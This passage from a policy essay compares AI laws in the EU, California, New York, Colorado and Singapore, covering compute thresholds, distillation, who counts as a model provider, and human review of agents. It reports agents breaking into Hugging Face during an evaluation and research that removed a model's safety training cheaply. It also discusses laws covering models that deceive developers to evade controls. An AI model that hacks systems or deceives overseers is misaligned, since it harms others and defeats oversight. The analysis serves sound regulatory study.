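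Her categories fit the cases fairly well. The main problem with Article 22 was uncertainty, which a court could reduce. The draft AI Act covered too little when it left out model makers, and Canada's newer check on training data covers too much when it extends to the public web. The clause on keeping a copy of the software made sense when suppliers delivered software, but many no longer do.

On this account, the speed of rulemaking matters less than the usual complaint suggests. Canada added its check on training data in 2025 and the US agencies wrote their exclusion in 2026, when everyone involved already knew about language models, so neither text was written too early to address them.

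To avoid such trouble, lawmakers are usually advised to write technology-neutral laws, which regulate what people do or how it affects others rather than a particular device. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit supports this advice, as do Article 35 and the law behind Moffatt's claim. But leaving out the name of a technology is not enough, since "intended purpose" and "quantitative estimates" name none and still caused trouble. Both terms described a kind of product that general-purpose models are not. New York's task force, by contrast, had a definition so neutral that it covered spreadsheets.

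Neutral wording also tends to be vague, which can leave companies unsure what a rule requires. A tribunal decided what "reasonable care" required of Air Canada only after the event. SCHUFA's customers still do not know how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision. A large bank can pay lawyers to estimate the answer, but a five-person firm may have to guess or give up the product.

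Precisely worded rules fail more easily, but their failures are easier to see. A Canadian official who read the clause on keeping software could tell at once that a rented model did not comply. Under a less precise rule, a lender that gives an applicant a language model's invented reason for refusing a loan may believe for years that it is obeying the law.

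## What this predicts for rules written since 2023

Legislators who wrote rules after ChatGPT's launch knew that one model could have many uses, and several chose criteria that do not depend on use. The EU's AI Act (which gained its duties for models during the final negotiations), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on developers that train models with a great deal of computing power. Colorado's legislature kept the older approach of regulating decisions about people.

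| Rule | Trigger | Addressee | When duties begin | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" tier | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The model's provider | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will | Model tests, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Mostly at release, with some duties for internal use | Published safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use |
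| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same, but large developers must file a statement before developing or operating a model in the state | Same, plus details of ownership |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A system's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person | The deployer, and a developer that offered the system for such decisions | Before the system is used, and again within 30 days of a bad outcome | Notice, explanation, human review on request |

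California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the new text brings the law closer to California's.

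### Estimating training operations

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

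GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations, about 3 percent of the EU threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its provider would have the EU's extra duties. The model would still be well below the threshold in California and New York, which a model of that size would cross only after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

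The estimate depends on a model's design as well as its size. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the EU threshold even though it is more than twice as large as the other model.

A rule triggered by the count avoids the problem that defeated the EU's 2021 draft, because a developer can calculate the count before anyone has chosen a use for the model. The rule also applies to someone who can comply, since the developer pays for the computing and designs the tests.

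### What the count leaves out

A model can perform better if it does more computing when somebody uses it. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the o1 model solved 74 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each, 83 percent when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The weights were the same each time, and none of the extra computing counts towards a training threshold.

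A developer can also gain ability with little training through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. Trial-and-error training brought it to 47 percent on the same competition, while training on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by the larger R1 model, brought it to 72.6 percent. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. California's definition counts a model's original training and later fine-tuning but does not mention the training of a separate model that supplied the examples.

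These laws call a model above the threshold a frontier model. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the current text in *S. 8828* does not.

Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computing over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. The estimate is rough. The plausible range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the wait could be anywhere from one and a half to four years.

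Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues from such trends that the link between computing and risk is too uncertain to justify a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend a threshold as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators should then base their requirements on tests of what each model can do. The amount of computing is easy to measure, developers know it early, and regulators can change the threshold.

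That is a good defence of a rule with a second stage. The EU's rule has one, because the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk on other grounds and can amend the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 1 January 2027, considering among other things whether outsiders could verify who is covered. But only the legislature can adopt those recommendations, and until it does, a dangerous model below 10²⁶ is outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

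Adjusting the threshold will not be simple either. Distillation and cheaper training are reasons to lower it, but a lower threshold would cover many ordinary models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies alter models that others built. The AI Act left unclear when such a company takes on a model provider's duties, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are meant to give legal certainty along the supply chain, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

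The guidelines generally presume that a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A new provider usually has to document only its own changes, but one that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on all the duties for such models.

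For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of its own documents, a large collection for most firms, would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. It would need 5,000 times as much text to become a provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

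This protects small firms from duties they could not perform, such as documenting how someone else trained a model, which the essay-marking firm would have struggled to do. But the amount of computing used in a modification is a poor measure of how much it changes the risk. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Someone who did this to a model would use far too little computing to become its provider under the one-third test.

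The one-third threshold is only a presumption, so the Commission can still find a significant change case by case. A firm that builds a high-risk system also remains responsible for that system. Neither helps much if the firm removes a model's safeguards and publishes the weights for general use.

The original provider's updates follow a different rule. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), all later training by the provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses. This deals sensibly with the stable-version assumption, because the provider's duties continue through every update, even when the version name changes.

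### Duties that begin at release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The report must include the model's intended uses, but a broad answer such as "general assistance" would probably be enough. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A system card can serve as the report, so the leading companies already publish most of what these laws require.

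Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that July during an OpenAI evaluation, before any customer deployment. That timing makes it unclear which laws applied to the break-in.

For an incident of this kind, the duty to publish a report on the model would not yet have begun. California's duty under SB 53 to report a "critical safety incident" does not depend on release, but the incident must involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody would therefore count only if the model had deceived its developer in this way. SB 53 excludes deception that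 a test was designed to elicit, but a test of hacking skill is not normally designed to make a model deceive its developer. A developer therefore could not rely on this exclusion just because the incident happened in a test.

These limits were deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential. Large developers must still send summaries of those assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state might therefore have learned about a risk of this sort beforehand, but the public would not have.

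The RAISE Act was not in force in July. It would have given a developer 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but it defines an incident the same way. In the EU, the answer may depend on whether the model came from a training run behind a product already on sale, since the guidelines treat everything from one large run as the same model. Ordinary laws against hacking and carelessness, by contrast, can apply at any stage.

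Release is still a convenient time for a public report, because outsiders can then compare it with the product. It is too late for duties meant to prevent accidents in the laboratory, where developers use their strongest models first. New York's filing requirement applies before release, but the statement a large developer files identifies its owners and contacts and doesn't describe the model's behaviour.

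### Colorado returns to decisions

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments.

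The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the result, and the decision must concern a listed area such as jobs, housing, credit or public benefits. The law thus avoids the word "solely", as Canada's directive did. California's separate rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses the output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person's involvement counts only if they understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

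Suppose the recruiter who had a chatbot rank 200 CVs works in Denver. The ranking affects who gets an interview, so the employer appears to be a deployer. General chatbots are exempt if their terms forbid use in such decisions and nobody "intended" them for that use, but this probably would not help the employer, because the recruiter plainly did intend it. The chatbot's provider has to supply documentation only if it offered the product for such decisions. The employer would have to explain the chatbot's role to rejected applicants and, if commercially reasonable, offer them human review.

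Under the law, an employer must give the system's name, version and developer on request, but only as far as the developer has supplied this information. A reviewer, though, must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. For a credit score, these factors form a short list, but for a chatbot's ranking, the employer would have to find them by experiment, as under Article 22.

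If the recruiter asks for half-page summaries instead, Colorado's law may not apply, because it excludes systems that summarise information for human review without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or other influential inference. Canada's scope guide covers such summaries. Colorado's exclusion keeps ordinary office software out of the law, but a bad summary can also keep an applicant from getting an interview.

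The state's attorney general has been writing the detailed rules. The August draft, described by Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, added duties for "midstream developers", which build another company's system into a product they supply to others. They would have to get the upstream developer's documentation and pass it to those they supply. This addresses the single-deployer problem directly, but it covers only documents that the upstream developer was already required to write.

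An October draft presumes that a system's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the result was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter may reach the same answer as the software for good reasons.

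The logical point is right, but only the employer can supply the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot know what the recruiter read. A presumption that the employer can rebut with ordinary records seems a fair answer to the problem of proof that Article 22 has had since it took effect.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Applicants cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the attorney general, who normally must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

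### Teams of agents and human reviewers

The computing thresholds in California, New York and the EU apply to each model separately. A company can run a dozen agents on several models, each below the threshold, and these laws do not count the models' combined computing. If the agents together can do something none could do alone, only rules on how they are used apply.

A team of agents may also let through errors that a single agent would catch. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Similarly, if one agent drafts a refund, a second approves it and a third pays it, each might rely on another to check the amount, and a wrong refund would go out.

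Safety-testing each model separately would miss this, because the fault would lie in how the deployer organised the team. Deployers should therefore test the whole team and assign the checking to a particular agent. A law requiring this would also have to name a responsible human, like the assistant deputy minister in Canada, because nobody can fine an agent.

Colorado's law works better for teams of agents than the thresholds do, because its duties depend on the decision being made. If three agents divide up a hiring process, the employer is responsible for the result, whichever models the agents run on. But the law excludes "routine scheduling" unless it materially affects who is selected. The agent that dropped an applicant for replying a day late seemed to be scheduling, and an employer could overlook its effect on selection in good faith.

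Legislators often rely on a person to catch such errors. If an agent takes 600 steps a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes five hours. Eight agents would need 40 hours of review a day, so the company would have to hire five people or let one person approve steps without reading them. Colorado avoids this by requiring review of a finished decision when the person affected requests it. The draft rules would also bar the reviewer from using automated decision technology for the review, which would make it more independent but slower.

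A deployer can instead limit what agents can do and keep human approval for a few actions, such as sending money or rejecting someone. This works only if the deployer can identify those actions in advance, and the late applicant's case shows how hard that can be.

### Singapore's three frameworks

Singapore has handled the same changes through planned revisions. In January 2019 its data protection commission issued a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* for companies. It advised them to use the likelihood and severity of harm to decide how closely a person should supervise an automated decision, which assumes that a company knows what the decision is. A second edition followed in 2020.

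In May 2024 the government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which it had set up, published a separate framework for generative AI. This one covers the supply chain and suggests dividing responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much control each has, as cloud computing companies do with their customers. It also adds incident reporting and outside testing. In January 2026 the regulator published a third framework, for agents. It advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can use and require human approval at important points instead of at every step. It also warns that people may approve actions too readily.

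Each framework responds to an assumption that failed in the previous one. Singapore released its generative AI framework only about 18 months after ChatGPT's launch and kept the original guidance for ordinary systems. The frameworks were easy to write partly because they are voluntary. They advise companies to take responsibility, but a rejected applicant has no legal claim under them if a company doesn't.

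Whether revision works also depends on what the reviewers look for. Canada reviewed its directive four times, but the clause on keeping a copy of the software still did not fit rented models. Singapore's officials did better by starting from the technology and writing a new document instead of editing an old one, as Canada's did. But Singapore is only one country and its guidance was voluntary, so its success is weak evidence that the same approach would work for binding law.

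### Five predictions

The older cases support only modest forecasts, because they are few and all are rules that people had already tried to apply to language models. Anyone who already knows which rules had trouble can also find an assumption to blame. With the GDPR counted once, the lack of a fixed purpose caused trouble in six of seven rules. Even if those seven were a random sample, which they were not, the true share among all such rules could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to over 99 percent.

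The predictions below are therefore informed guesses, each with a result that would prove it wrong:

1. Regulators will find that training thresholds alone miss models they want to cover. By the end of 2028, the EU or California will have lowered its threshold, added another test or brought in a model below the threshold. The prediction is wrong if neither has done any of these.
2. The EU's one-third test will make almost nobody a provider. It is wrong if, by the end of 2027, the Commission has publicly treated more than five companies as providers because they modified another company's model.
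3. Colorado's early disputes will mostly concern whether a system's output influenced the decision, because the person affected is easy to identify and the influence is not. It is wrong if most of the first five contested enforcement cases turn on something else.
4. California or New York will extend incident reporting to some serious events that injure nobody and happen before release. It is wrong if both laws still have their present definitions of an incident at the end of 2028.
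5. Companies that promise human approval of every step an agent takes will not get careful review. It is wrong if a field study finds reviewers catching at least nine in ten planted errors while each approves several hundred steps a day.

The second prediction is the safest, since the Commission expects much the same. The fourth is the least certain because it depends on what legislators do, and California's narrowed the definition in 2025.
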